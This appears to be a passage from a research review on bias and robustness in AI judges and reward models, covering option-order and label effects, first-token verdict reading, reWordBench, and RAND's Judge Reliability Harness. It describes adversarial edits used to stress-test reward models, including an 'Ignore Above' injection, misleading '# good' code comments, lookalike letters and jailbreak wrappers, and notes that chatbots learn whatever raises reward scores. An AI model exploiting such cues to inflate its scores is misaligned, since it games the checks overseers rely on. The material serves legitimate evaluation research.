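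### Score levels and option names

Judges that give scores also choose from a list, since a rubric that runs from "1: poor" to "5: excellent" has five options, each with a name and a position. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) rearranged such rubrics so that every score appeared equally often in every position. Six judges on four datasets showed position bias, though its form varied by judge. When a prompt contained several criteria, their order also mattered.

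*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reordered the score levels and, separately, changed the symbols that name them. Neither change altered the overall distribution of scores much, except for Qwen3-8B, a small model. This is limited reassurance, because many individual scores could have changed while the distribution stayed the same.

Numbers are also less neutral than letters. A rubric can define 1 as the best score, but 5 usually means good, and a judge may follow that convention instead of the rubric. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tests judges for this by reversing the scale.

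When options are named with words, the names can influence a judge's verdict more than the definitions do. The clearest evidence comes from typed decision models, which return a probability for each option in a fixed list instead of writing text. Some developers use them as cheap judges. The caller gives each option a name and a definition. *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (2026) tested one such model, Laya, on 683 questions with three to sixteen options. Replacing the names with letters but keeping the definitions changed 52.4% of its decisions and cut its accuracy from 56.4% to 27.8%. Attaching each original name to a neighbouring option's definition changed 79.7% of its decisions and cut its accuracy to 15.5%.

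*Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (2026) traced the effect to the prompt. Of the four systems it examined, only the three that put the option's name beside its definition in the model's input showed the effect. Removing the name eliminated the effect, and adding the name to the fourth system's input produced it, with no change to any model's weights. This evidence is cleaner than the results of removing letters from exam questions, because the method of reading the answer stayed the same.

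The order of the options can still matter more than their names. *Typed Decision Models on Tabular Data* (2026) tested the two effects separately on GPT-6 Luna Decisions, which always gave the same decision when a request was repeated. Reversing the options changed 12–23% of its decisions, depending on the task, and renaming them changed 8–17%. Another model, Clef, did well on the order test partly because its code sorts the options before the model reads them. Sorting guarantees consistency, but if the model favours whichever option comes first, sorting gives the same option that advantage every time.

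### Reading the verdict from the first token

PriDe and CalibraEval need the probability the judge assigns to each letter. These probabilities usually come from the first token, the first piece of text the judge would write. *Look at the Text* (2024) warned that newer models often give fuller responses, which makes the first token a less reliable guide to the answer.

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, measured how this affects swap tests. They gave five small open-weight judges pairs of answers and asked them to reply with exactly one character. They took whichever verdict letter had the higher probability as the first token, even if the judge would have started with neither, and compared it with the verdict the judge reached when it could write freely. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult technical pairs, three Qwen3 judges failed to start with a verdict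 on 12% to 49% of pairs in at least one of the two answer orders. Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini did so on under 3%.

On 924 such pairs, the forced reading changed with the order 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when the judge could write. Nearly all the changes in the forced reading came from the judge choosing the first answer both times. The 42-point gap applies only to these pairs; over all pairs, the forced reading overstated the rate of changed verdicts by at most 22 points.

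Accuracy moved by less than one point in seven of the ten combinations of judge, benchmark and letters, and by 6.7 points at most. This makes sense because a judge that picks the first answer in both orders is right exactly half the time, and these judges were already close to guessing on the affected pairs. A developer who checks only accuracy would have little reason to suspect the forced reading.

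The names of the options mattered here too. Qwen3-8B had these results on JudgeBench:

| Names | Started with a verdict in both orders | Changed verdicts, forced reading | Changed verdicts, writing allowed where needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| X/Y | 50.6% | 73.1% | 51.1% |
| A/B | 66.1% | 84.7% | 70.0% |
| 1/2 | 67.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% |

In the last column, the researchers let the judge write only when it did not start with a verdict. Replacing X/Y with 1/2 still raised the share of changed verdicts by 27 points. Swap consistency therefore depends on the option names as well as the judge, so a report of it is incomplete without the names.

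A judge that starts with a letter may not stick to it. In a sample of pairs where four of the judges started with a verdict, their reasoning then led to the other answer in up to 5.5% of cases. The study covers only models with at most 8 billion parameters, so the size of these errors in larger judges is unknown. But Zheng and colleagues also read their open models' answers from first-token probabilities, so some of the letter bias they found may come from that method.

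### Labels that name the author

Unlike a letter, a label such as "written by another language model" might contain information about the quality of an answer, and judges respond to it.

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, used a crossed design to separate the stated author from the real one. Ten models each selected 20 story ingredients from a shared pool of 200, so that writing style could not reveal which model had made a selection. The same models then rated the selections on a 7-point scale for originality, coherence and two other qualities. The researchers paired each judge's own selections with others that it had rated about equally without labels. They then labeled each selection as either the judge's own or another language model's, whether or not that was true.

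Labeling a selection as the judge's own raised its average score by 0.43 points compared with labeling it as another model's. The real author made no significant difference, as expected from the matching. Six judges raised scores for work labeled as their own and lowered them for work labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised scores for "own" work, and GPT-5.5 only lowered scores for work labeled as another's. When the test was repeated with research proposals, the "own" label raised scores for novelty but lowered them for feasibility, so the label does not simply make judges more lenient.

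Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested the labels "LLM" and "TradML" (traditional machine learning) on summaries. Most of their tests used two paraphrases by the same model, and when two people checked 100 pairs, they called 94 and 92 of them ties. Five small judges nevertheless always picked a winner under the basic prompt. The table gives the share of 1,000 comparisons in which they chose summary 1:

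| Judge | No labels | 1 is "LLM", 2 is "TradML" | 1 is "TradML", 2 is "LLM" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 54% | 100% | 80% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47% | 86% | 76% |
| Mistral-7B | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 46% | 75% | 75% |
| Zephyr-7B | 51% | 100% | 100% |

Adding labels changed the verdicts, but most of the shift went to summary 1, whichever label it had. Tapwal and colleagues interpret these results as strong anchoring on the labels, but a judge that favoured "LLM" should have moved to summary 2 when the labels changed places, and none did. Exchanging the labels made no difference for three of the judges, and only Gemma and Llama showed any preference for "LLM" itself.

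The author's identity can be useful evidence when a judge can't check a claim. If a pharmacist wrote a claim about drug doses, for example, a higher score for accuracy may be reasonable. A judge doesn't need this evidence to assess coherence, because everything relevant is in the text. When a strong model judges its own work, there may be grounds to expect the work to be better than average, but that expectation should count for little once the model has read it. Relying on a model's reputation is especially inappropriate in a benchmark that compares models, because it partly assumes the result that the benchmark is supposed to establish.

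A judge's instructions can also establish that names should not affect the verdict. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, told judges to ignore the assistants' names, then replaced "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" with the names of real models, putting the more famous name on the worse answer. After subtracting the verdict changes that occurred when the test was repeated unchanged, they found a bias of more than 5 points in three of eight typed decision models and in none of five language-model judges from 2026.

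## Rewording and reformatting the answers shown to reward models

Rewording an answer, unlike moving or relabelling it, can change its meaning. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem for reward models, which are trained to give a response a numerical score. Developers use the scores to train chatbots or to pick the best of several responses. A chatbot trained on these scores learns whatever raises them, including phrasing unrelated to quality.

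### How a reward model ranks two responses

Most reward models take a prompt x and a single response y and return a score RM(x, y). When two responses are compared, the one with the higher score wins. Because the model scores them separately, their order and letter labels can't affect the result. Scoring also involves no random sampling, so repeating an input gives practically the same score, and testers don't need to correct for chance.

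Wu and colleagues started from RewardBench, a standard test of reward models with 2,985 items. Each item has a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response, with the choice serving as the gold label. Ranking accuracy is the share of items on which a model ranks the chosen response above the rejected one. The researchers tested ten models from the top of the RewardBench leaderboard in December 2024. Seven of them score one response at a time, and three are language models that read both responses and pick A or B. The researchers added GPT-4o in the version published in November 2025.

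They do not require the score itself to stay the same. Putting quotation marks around a response keeps its meaning but arguably makes its style worse, which could justify a lower score. If both responses get the same quotation marks, though, the ranking should hold:

RM(x, y_w) > RM(x, y_l) exactly when RM(x̃, ỹ_w) > RM(x̃, ỹ_l)

Here y_w is the chosen response, y_l is the rejected one, and the tilde marks transformed text. The relation assumes that the edit harms both responses equally. This assumption is reasonable for quotation marks but less so for typos, which can ruin a three-word answer but barely affect a long one.

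### The 28 transformations

One of the paper's running examples asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. The chosen response is "Dolphin and shark." The rejected one lists three animals instead of two (sharks, whales and dolphins).

The paper's nine "controlled" transformations use fixed templates. One puts ten quotation marks on each side of the prompt and the responses. Another appends a made-up Twitter handle, an idea from CheckList. "Ignore Above" pastes the chosen response in front of the prompt and tells the model to disregard it. Two more encode the prompt with a cipher that shifts every letter, one by 13 places and the other by 2.

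Ten naturalistic transformations imitate the noise in real inputs. In one, a language model paraphrases the prompt and both responses, so that the prompt now asks for species "that inhabit the sea". Others translate the text into Spanish and back five times, convert it to speech and back, add typos, delete a word, or replace letters with lookalikes from other alphabets. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these transformations are not guaranteed to preserve meaning. In their own examples, converting the text to speech and back turns the chosen response into "Dolphin in Shark." and changes "sharks" to "sharps" in the rejected one. For the translation, speech and deletion transformations, they required a similarity of at least 0.7 between the old and new text, as measured by another model. They also inspected the transformed inputs by hand but give no error rate.

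The remaining nine target mathematics, code and safety. In RewardBench, every correct mathematics solution has its final answer in a box, and every wrong one has it under the heading "Answer". "Swap Format" exchanges the two layouts. One of the code transformations adds the comment "# bad" to every line of the correct program and "# good" to every line of the wrong one. Another appends the wrong program to the correct one and vice versa, which doesn't change the output because the first program has already returned its result. For safety, four transformations wrap a harmful request in a jailbreak, a prompt designed to make a chatbot comply, to test whether the reward model still prefers the refusal.

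### How far accuracy fell

The table gives ranking accuracy before and after some of the transformations for four of the ten models. The accuracies before transformation vary because each transformation applies to a different part of RewardBench.

| Transformation | Skywork-Reward-Llama-8B | QRM-8B | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-27B | Skywork-Critic-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter handle | 92% → 90% | 71% → 80% | 85% → 84% | 93% → 93% |
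| Ignore Above | 91% → 82% | 71% → 68% | 79% → 64% | 95% → 81% |
| Paraphrase | 91% → 75% | 75% → 65% | 83% → 68% | 92% → 82% |
| Lookalike letters | 90% → 59% | 75% → 55% | 83% → 63% | 92% → 59% |
| Swap Format | 95% → 73% | 55% → 53% | 91% → 71% | 97% → 83% |
| "# bad" and "# good" | 93% → 22% | 70% → 18% | 80% → 39% | 99% → 42% |
| Other program appended | 93% → 15% | 70% → 21% | 80% → 49% | 99% → 49% |

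Averaged over each group, with equal weight for every transformation, the same models lost this many percentage points:

| Group | Skywork-Reward-Llama-8B | QRM-8B | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-27B | Skywork-Critic-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled | 9 | −2 | 9 | 6 |
| Naturalistic | 10 | 1 | 15 | 8 |
| Targeted | 20 | 7 | 18 | 13 |

Across all ten models, the average loss was about 9 points in the controlled group and 19 in the targeted group. Losses varied widely by type of change. Quotation marks, extra spaces and Twitter handles never caused any model to lose more than 2 points, while replacing letters with lookalikes, a change human readers can't see, brought most models close to guessing.

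On the code items, the misleading comments did the most damage. In a milder version, where every line of both programs had the comment "# bad", the accuracy of GRM-3B, the smallest model, fell only from 96% to 90%. When the comments on the wrong program were changed to "# good", it fell to 10%. Adding comments did little harm by itself, but the model relied on their content to judge the code.

Some drops in accuracy have less to do with wording. The 8-billion-parameter GRM model fell from 92% to 19% when the cipher shifted the prompt's letters by two places, but the prompt printed in the paper wrongly describes this cipher as a shift of 13, so the model had bad instructions for decoding the question. One jailbreak lowered a 70-billion-parameter evaluator from 91% to 8%, while Skywork's 8-billion-parameter critic rose from 91% to 96% on the same prompts. The classifier that scored highest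 on the original RewardBench was no longer the best after 18 of the 28 transformations, so ranking models on unaltered items may not show which is best on messier ones.

### Accuracy drops and changed rankings

All these figures depend on gold labels, and they can hide instability even when the labels are good. Suppose a reward model ranks 100 pairs before and after a paraphrase, with these invented results:

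| | Correct after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before | 70 | 10 |
| Wrong before | 10 | 10 |

Accuracy is 80% both times, so the drop is zero. But the model changed its preferred response on 20 pairs. The ten new errors cancelled out the ten corrections. In general,

accuracy drop = (correct to wrong) − (wrong to correct)

flip rate = (correct to wrong) + (wrong to correct)

A tester needs labels to tell the two kinds of change apart, but can count their total without labels just by checking whether the same response won both times. Anyone with the reWordBench scores could compute the flip rate this way, ignoring which response the dataset marks as chosen.

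The paper reports accuracies, not the share of rankings that flipped, but that share must be at least as large as the change in accuracy. When the model is right more than half the time both before and after the edit, the flip rate also can't exceed the sum of the two error rates. Extra spaces around punctuation took Skywork-Reward-Llama-8B from 92% to 91%, so between 1% and 17% of its rankings changed. Adding a Twitter handle, a meaningless string, to the end of both responses changed at least 9% of QRM-8B's rankings. Because its accuracy rose by 9 points, the paper's measure records a negative drop, which looks like a good result.

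"Ignore Above", the appended programs and the misleading comments need labels for another reason. They treat the chosen response differently from the rejected one, so the tester has to know which is which. A label-free version could apply each edit both ways round, for example by putting "# bad" on one program and then on the other, and count how often the winner changes to match the comment.

Accuracy and stability also come apart in practice. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)*, had vision-language models score a robot's progress from 1 to 5, while rewording the description of its goal. Two of their measures need no labels. The flip rate is the share of rewordings that turn a failing score (1 or 2) into a passing one (4 or 5), or the reverse, compared with the original description. The crossing rate is the share of robot recordings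 that get both a failing and a passing score somewhere among the rewordings. With synonyms swapped in, two models had these results:

| Model | Average error against human scores | Flip rate | Crossing rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude-Sonnet-4.6 | 1.00 | 1.3% | 5.1% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 1.01 | 18.8% | 59.3% |

The models are equally good if judged only by error. The error measure averages a recording's scores over all rewordings before comparing the result with the human score, so a 1 and a 5 become a 3 and the disagreement is hidden. Jeung and colleagues also had models pick the best of several recordings. Among models with similar error, those with lower crossing rates picked recordings in which the robot had made more progress.

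### How far the scores move

A reward model can rank two responses the same way after a paraphrase even though their scores change a great deal. Suppose the scores are 0.90 and 0.30 before the paraphrase, and 0.55 and 0.50 after it. The same response wins, but its lead has shrunk from 0.60 to 0.05. This matters in reinforcement learning, where the size of the reward affects what the chatbot learns. Wu and colleagues found large shifts in scores even for some transformations that hardly affected accuracy. A tester can measure these shifts without labels by averaging the absolute change in each score or in the gap between the two responses' scores.

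Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Auditor*, built a statistical test on the gap. They turn it into the model's confidence in the chosen response,

σ(RM(x, y_w) − RM(x, y_l)),

where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For each pair, they subtract the confidence after an edit from the confidence before it. The average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences gives the effect size. In tests of 26 reward models on chat responses, replacing words in the responses with synonyms significantly lowered confidence in 20 models, and translating the responses did so in 22. Typos in the prompt did so in only 11. Some of these falls may be legitimate, however. In one passage Zang and colleagues describe the edited responses as having the same "semantic core", and in another they write that synonyms and translation alter it.

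Their test detects only falls in average confidence, so it can also miss instability. For one Skywork model, reformatting the responses in Markdown had an effect size of −0.489, a rise in confidence larger than many of the falls that counted as failures. This rise is desirable if the aim is to keep the chosen response ahead, but it is still a large change caused by layout. The test does not address whether layout and length should count as part of quality.

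Scores for longer documents show a similar pattern. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (2026) examined AI judges that rate peer reviews of scientific papers. Language models reworded 674 human reviews, producing 4,044 rewrites that kept the original judgments and arguments. GPT-5-mini scored the originals and the rewrites on 29 measures from four earlier papers, using the original prompts. None of the measures was supposed to concern style, yet scores on 23 of them shifted significantly.

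Whether polishing by a language model raised or lowered a review's score depended on who designed the rubric. One overall score rose by 5.6 points out of 100 for the polished reviews, and a rating of comprehensiveness rose by 0.38 on a scale of 0 to 5. But a rating of analytical depth fell by 1.2 on a scale of 1 to 10. That rating is one of five measures that compare each review with one written by a human, and all five fell.

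The rewrites seem mostly sound. Two graduate students read each of 50 sampled pairs, and in 94% of their judgments, both versions would give an author essentially the same feedback. The study's standard for robustness is harder to defend. Seven measures passed because their average shift was reliably smaller than a fifth of the standard deviation of the shifts. A measure can therefore pass because its scores are erratic. A count of the insights in each review fell by only 0.36 on average and passed, but the standard deviation of its changes was 5.3 insights, so the count for an individual review could easily move by several insights in either direction. Some of that movement is probably random, but the study reports no repeat scoring of unchanged reviews that would show how much.

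### Training the model to score paraphrases alike

Wu and colleagues also tried to fix the problem. Ordinary training shows a reward model responses with human scores and penalises the squared error. They added a second penalty for scoring a response y differently from its paraphrase ỹ. If s is the human score, training minimises the average of

(RM(x, y) − s)² + α(RM(x, y) − RM(x, ỹ))²

with α set to 10. Suppose s is 0.8 and the model gives the original 0.7 and the paraphrase 0.5. The first term is 0.01 and the second is 10 × 0.04 = 0.40. If the model instead gave both versions 0.6, the first term would rise to 0.04 and the second would vanish. The total falls from 0.41 to 0.04 even though the original's score is now further from the truth, so this objective will accept some error in exchange for agreement.

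They trained the model on HelpSteer2, a set of open-ended conversations, and used only paraphrases because nobody can list every way in which an input might vary. Accuracy changed as follows, with the ordinary model on the left of each arrow:

| RewardBench subset | Original items | Transformed items | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% → 90.5% | 78.3% → 82.6% | 15.3 → 7.9 |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% → 66.4% | 54.1% → 57.7% | 16.6 → 8.7 |
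| Safety | 84.6% → 78.9% | 75.3% → 73.1% | 9.2 → 5.8 |
| Reasoning | 86.6% → 84.9% | 65.9% → 69.1% | 20.7 → 15.8 |

The penalty shrank the drop in accuracy on every subset, but partly by lowering accuracy on the original items. In the paper's headline result, the penalty roughly halved the drop on Chat Hard, a set of conversations with subtle differences between the responses, but more than half of that gain came from lower accuracy on the originals. On Safety, accuracy fell on both kinds of item, and the drop shrank only because accuracy fell more on the originals. Wu and colleagues reply that accuracy on the original items may be inflated, because models can overfit to a popular benchmark, and that accuracy on transformed items is a better guide. The penalty raised accuracy on transformed items by 3 to 4 points on three subsets and lowered it by 2 on Safety.

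The simpler approach of adding the paraphrases as extra training examples with the same human score also reduced the drop, but by less. The explicit penalty's benefit therefore did not come only from the extra data.

The researchers then used both reward models to choose the best of 64 responses from a chatbot. They also trained the chatbot on responses chosen this way. Llama-3-70B compared the resulting outputs and preferred those from the penalised model in up to 59% of cases. Among pairs of nearly equal length, the figures were 58% and 57% for choosing among 64 responses and 52% for the trained chatbot. With 100 to 250 pairs in each comparison, 52% is indistinguishable from chance. Llama-3-70B had also written the training paraphrases, so the penalised model may have learned some of its preferences. A human comparison would be better evidence.

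### General invariance or familiar paraphrases

The model seems to have learned more than just to ignore Llama's paraphrases, because it also improved on other transformations. On Chat, the average drop for those transformations fell from 15.9 to 8.3 points. As the penalty grew stronger, the model also became steadily less vulnerable to "Ignore Above", which looks nothing like a paraphrase.

The results don't quite fit the opposite explanation either. On Chat Hard, the accuracy drop for paraphrases, which the model had trained on, shrank only from 6.6 to 6.4 points, while the drop for the other transformations shrank from 17.1 to 8.9. If the model had first learned to ignore paraphrasing and then extended that skill, paraphrases should have improved most. The penalty may have made the scores less responsive to changes of every kind, including some that matter. The lower accuracy on the original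 items is consistent with this. Directional relations could test it, but all 28 transformations in reWordBench are meant to leave the ranking unchanged.

A later method, Crome, trains reward models to respond to differences in quality and ignore irrelevant ones. In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) used Gemini 2.0 Flash to identify five qualities of a good answer, such as factual accuracy, and to rewrite answers so that one quality was better or worse. The reward model is trained to prefer the better version. It is also trained to score two answers as tied when they are paired with an unrelated question, since neither answers it. The training doesn't include any of the reWordBench transformations.

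Wu and colleagues had not released their data, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt the benchmark from the paper and used GPT-4o for the paraphrases. They compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that adds answers taken from other questions:

| Training | Original RewardBench | Rebuilt reWordBench |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 72.7% |

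Crome did better than RRM on 21 of 23 transformations. However, it led by 5.3 points before any transformation and by 8.0 points after, so most of its advantage comes from ranking answers better in general. The 8.0-point lead may also be overstated. Elsewhere the paper puts Crome's relative fall in accuracy at 19.78%, which implies an accuracy of about 70.5% on the transformed items and would make Crome only slightly more robust than RRM.

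Srivastava and colleagues didn't test Wu and colleagues' penalty directly, but they tested a similar approach, a variant of Crome that replaces the unrelated questions with paraphrases labelled as ties. This variant produced a more robust reward model than training on the better and worse answers alone, but it wasn't the best variant on either benchmark. The most robust variant on reWordBench used ties in which a language model rewrites the worse answer to match the content of the better one while keeping the worse answer's style. Srivastava and colleagues suspect that paraphrases vary too little to represent the differences a reward model encounters in use, and that some accidentally change the content. They leave open whether Crome itself would stay robust to a kind of irrelevant cue unlike any in its training.

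## Deciding which changes should leave a score unchanged

An order swap should almost never change a correct verdict. Extra spaces, a paraphrase or a longer answer may justify a different verdict, depending on what the judge is meant to reward. RAND's Judge Reliability Harness (2026) runs the same list of tests on every judge, while SANE (2026) has an AI agent read a judge's criterion and design tests to suit it.

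### One list for every judge

RAND, a US research organisation, released *Judge Reliability Harness* as open-source software in February 2026 and described it in a paper the following month. The harness uses a language model to alter responses from a benchmark and a second model to check the alterations. A person can then accept, edit or reject them before the judge scores the responses.

In six of the tests, the score should stay the same. Three change only the white space, by adding or removing blank lines between paragraphs, inserting clusters of extra spaces within lines, or indenting lines. The other three paraphrase, expand or shorten the response. A repetition test sends identical copies. The label flip rewrites a response to clearly break the rubric, so the verdict should change. For judges that grade on a scale, the harness also writes new responses aimed at each score level.

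The RAND researchers tried the harness on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, all of which newer models had overtaken by late 2026. They used four benchmarks. PERSUADE is a collection of essays by American school students, which the judges graded from 1 to 6. HarmBench covers harmful replies, FORTRESS covers misuse that threatens national security or public safety, and both mostly need a yes/no verdict. AgentHarm covers transcripts of AI agents that users have asked to do something harmful. To limit costs, the researchers sampled ten items from each of the first three benchmarks and sixteen from AgentHarm. (Some of the HarmBench results, such as 53.33%, fit fifteen items better than ten.)

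The table shows the share of scores that *Judge Reliability Harness* counts as correct, averaged over the four judges. The paper numbers its format tests, and the names here are based on the assumption that the numbers follow the order in which the paper describes the tests. A dash means the paper gives no result.

| Test | PERSUADE | HarmBench | FORTRESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 37.5% | 68.2% | 83.3% |
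| Blank lines | 35.0% | 61.7% | 72.5% |
| Extra spaces | 52.5% | 55.0% | 82.5% |
| Indentation | 40.0% | 50.0% | 80.0% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 71.7% | 57.5% |
| Longer version | 42.5% | 76.7% | 65.0% |
| Shorter version | 47.5% | – | 72.5% |
| Label flip | – | 63.3% | 50.0% |

The researchers conclude that changes in formatting reduce reliability more than changes in wording do. On PERSUADE, the judges failed about half to two thirds of the format tests and 40% of the paraphrase tests. But they also failed 62.5% of the tests in which nothing changed, so the format failures may not be due to formatting.

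### Matching an expected score

The failure rate for paraphrased essays is 22.5 points lower than the rate for identical copies, the usual baseline. An excess flip rate that far below zero suggests that the failure rates measure something other than flipped verdicts.

They do. The harness passes a judge if its score on the altered response equals an expected score, whatever score the judge gave the original. Suppose the expected score for an essay is 4:

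| Score for the original | Score after the change | Invariance test | Harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | Pass | Pass |
| 4 | 3 | Fail | Fail |
| 3 | 3 | Pass | Fail |
| 3 | 4 | Fail | Pass |

When the judge's first score is a 3, the two methods give opposite results. The harness always fails a judge that gives this essay a 3 every time, even though the score never changes.

A failure can therefore come from inaccuracy, randomness or sensitivity to the change. Suppose spacing has no effect on a judge. On half the essays, the score it usually gives is the expected one, and it gives its usual score in 80% of runs. On the other half, it hits the expected score by luck in 10% of runs. Its result on a format test will be

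0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.45,

so a judge that ignores spacing completely fails 55% of the tests about spacing. That is close to the real failure rates on PERSUADE.

The expected scores can also contain errors. In *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, Uto (2026) notes that human raters inevitably make mistakes when grading essays, which limits how closely any automated grader can agree with them, and derives ceilings on that agreement for individual datasets. If the harness takes its expected scores from PERSUADE's human grades, even an ideal judge would fail to match some of them.

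The paper doesn't explain how it sets the expected score for the repetition test. If it uses the human grades there too, 37.5% is the judges' accuracy on unaltered essays, and the format tests should be compared with it. By that comparison, accuracy was 2.5 points lower with blank lines, 2.5 points higher with indentation and 15 points higher with extra spaces, which doesn't show that odd spacing made the judges worse. The differences are also within the range of chance. Each judge graded about ten essays per test, so a single essay moves its result by 10 points, and the average over four judges has a standard error of roughly 8 points, even ignoring that they graded the same essays.

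The general conclusion about formatting and wording does not hold when results on the other benchmarks are compared with repetition in the same way, because different changes matter on each benchmark. On HarmBench, the format tests were 7 to 18 points lower than repetition, and paraphrase was slightly higher. On FORTRESS, the format tests were 1 to 11 points lower than repetition, and paraphrase was 26 points lower.

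Exact matching also treats a score that is one point off the same as a score that is four points off. The paper's appendix gives average errors, which rank the essay tests differently. The judges missed the expected score less often on paraphrased essays than on any of the format tests, but their average miss was about 2.4 points on a six-level scale. With extra spaces or indentation, a typical miss was 1.1 points. Averaged over all essays, the error was larger for paraphrase (0.95 points) than for extra spaces (0.50) or indentation (0.68), but smaller than for blank lines (1.30).

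The ranking of the judges also depends on the measure. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the expected score most often, in 53% of cases averaged over the eight PERSUADE tests, against 48% for GPT-4o. But GPT-4o had a smaller average error, at 0.66 points against Gemini's 0.81. The paper's main text reports much lower errors for PERSUADE, from 0.23 to 0.48 points, but these cover only the responses that the harness generated for each score level, where all four judges did best. Average error suits a six-point scale better than the rate of exact matches, and *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), another RAND study of AI judges, used it as the main measure on PERSUADE.

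Comparing scores with an expected value exposes a judge that gives every essay the same grade, which invariance tests can't do, but it requires trustworthy expected scores. A tester who has them can report both measures by also recording the judge's score for the original, which takes one more call per item.

When a test makes a change that should alter the verdict, the natural standard is an expected verdict. On AgentHarm, the researchers edited transcripts to add or remove violations. Claude Opus 4.5, which replaced Sonnet 4.5 there, and Gemini 2.5 Pro both reached 81% accuracy, but they had opposite faults that an invariance test would not have revealed. Claude missed 31% of the violations and wrongly flagged 6% of the clean transcripts, while Gemini missed 12.5% and wrongly flagged 25%.

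### Spacing, length and wording in essay grades

If the harness had recorded both scores and found that extra spaces changed half the grades, whether that was a fault would depend on the rubric. Raters graded the PERSUADE essays on the 1–6 scale of the SAT, a US college admissions test. The SAT criteria are a well-developed argument, good organisation, apt vocabulary, varied sentences and few errors in grammar and mechanics, with no mention of spacing. A strict marker might count stray spaces as errors in mechanics, but they are very weak evidence of how well somebody writes, so expecting the same grade seems fair.

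Other rubrics do reward layout. ACARA's *2026 NAPLAN Writing marking guide* (2026), which covers persuasive essays in Australia's national school tests, divides 48 marks among ten criteria, with up to three marks for dividing the text into paragraphs that help the reader follow the argument. Removing the blank lines between paragraphs can make it harder to see where they begin, so a lower mark may be correct on this rubric. Extra spaces inside a line still shouldn't change the mark. One of the harness's format tests can therefore be valid for a rubric when another isn't.

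It is harder to decide whether a change in length should leave a score unchanged. Researchers often treat a preference for longer answers as a bias, and it is one when the extra words add nothing that the criterion values. But ACARA awards up to five marks for ideas, and much of the difference between low and high marks is how fully the student elaborates them. The top mark for persuasive devices requires sustained use, which takes about a page of writing. The harness lengthens responses by adding explanation, which a marker using ACARA's guide should reward, so a judge that gives the longer essay the same mark could be wrong. A fairer test of length bias would repeat points already made, or pad sentences with empty phrases, and require that the mark not rise.

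Assuming that a paraphrase should leave a score unchanged is riskier than it looks. In *Content vs. Form*, Kunievsky and Pertusi (2026) used PERSUADE to study how much of the grade gap between richer and poorer students comes from writing style. They had GPT-4o rewrite about 20,000 of the essays at six levels of style, from very weak to excellent, with instructions to keep every argument and example. They discarded rewrites that GPT-4o judged to have changed the content, at most 4% at any level. They then trained a statistical model on the human grades to estimate the grades the rewrites would have received.

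Style alone moved the predicted grade by between a few tenths of a point and well over a point. When GPT-4o received no instructions about style, its rewrites scored higher on average than the originals, and about as high as rewrites aimed at level 4. One student's paragraph shows why. It described summer projects as "teached designed", while the plain rewrite said that teachers "crafted" them. The argument is the same, but a grader who follows the SAT rubric should notice the better English.

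No human graded the rewrites, so the sizes of these shifts are uncertain. Kunievsky and Pertusi also found style and content hard to separate. Measures of style explained 71% to 75% of the variation in the human grades, measures of content explained 64% to 66%, and combining them explained hardly more than style alone. Still, the effect is in the direction one would expect from the rubric.

This casts doubt on the harness's paraphrase test for essays. GPT-4o-mini wrote the paraphrases, and if it cleaned up weak student prose, many of them deserved a higher grade than the original. That might explain why the judges' errors were so large, although the paper doesn't report whether the scores were too high or too low. The RAND researchers reviewed the altered essays and accepted all of them without edits because they appeared to do what the tests required. That kind of review can catch bad paraphrases,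 but it doesn't establish that a good paraphrase deserves the same grade as the original.

### The same edit under different criteria

The next table applies this reasoning to six criteria a judge might use for a summary of a document. Faithfulness means the document supports every claim in the summary, and coverage means the summary includes the document's important points. The paraphrase keeps all the summary's claims. The added detail is relevant, accurate, politely worded and missing from the original summary.

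| Criterion | Stray spaces and blank lines | Paraphrase | Added detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | No change | No change | No change |
| Coverage | No change | No change | Up |
| Concision | No change | Undetermined | Down |
| Fluency | Undetermined | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Professionalism | Down | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| Toxicity | No change | Undetermined | No increase |

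*SANE* uses four of these cases to argue against fixed lists of tests. Layout may be irrelevant to faithfulness but matter for professionalism, and added detail should lower a concision score but raise a coverage score if it fills a gap. The other expected results follow from ordinary readings of the criteria, and a judge's instructions can change them. For example, adding a supported claim would ordinarily leave a faithfulness score unchanged, but it should raise the score if the judge is told to measure the share of claims that the document supports. A summary with four supported claims out of five would then go from 80% to 83%.

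Paraphrasing should leave the score unchanged for only two of the six criteria, though testers often treat it as the standard harmless edit. A paraphrase can be longer than the original, which affects concision. It can be clumsier, which affects fluency, or more casual, which affects professionalism. It can also replace an insult with a milder one, which reduces toxicity even though the claim is the same.

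"Undetermined" means the edit is too loosely defined to predict its effect on the score. The tester can often define it more tightly. For example, a paraphrase of the same length should not change a concision score, and rewording only the neutral sentences in an abusive message should not change its toxicity score.

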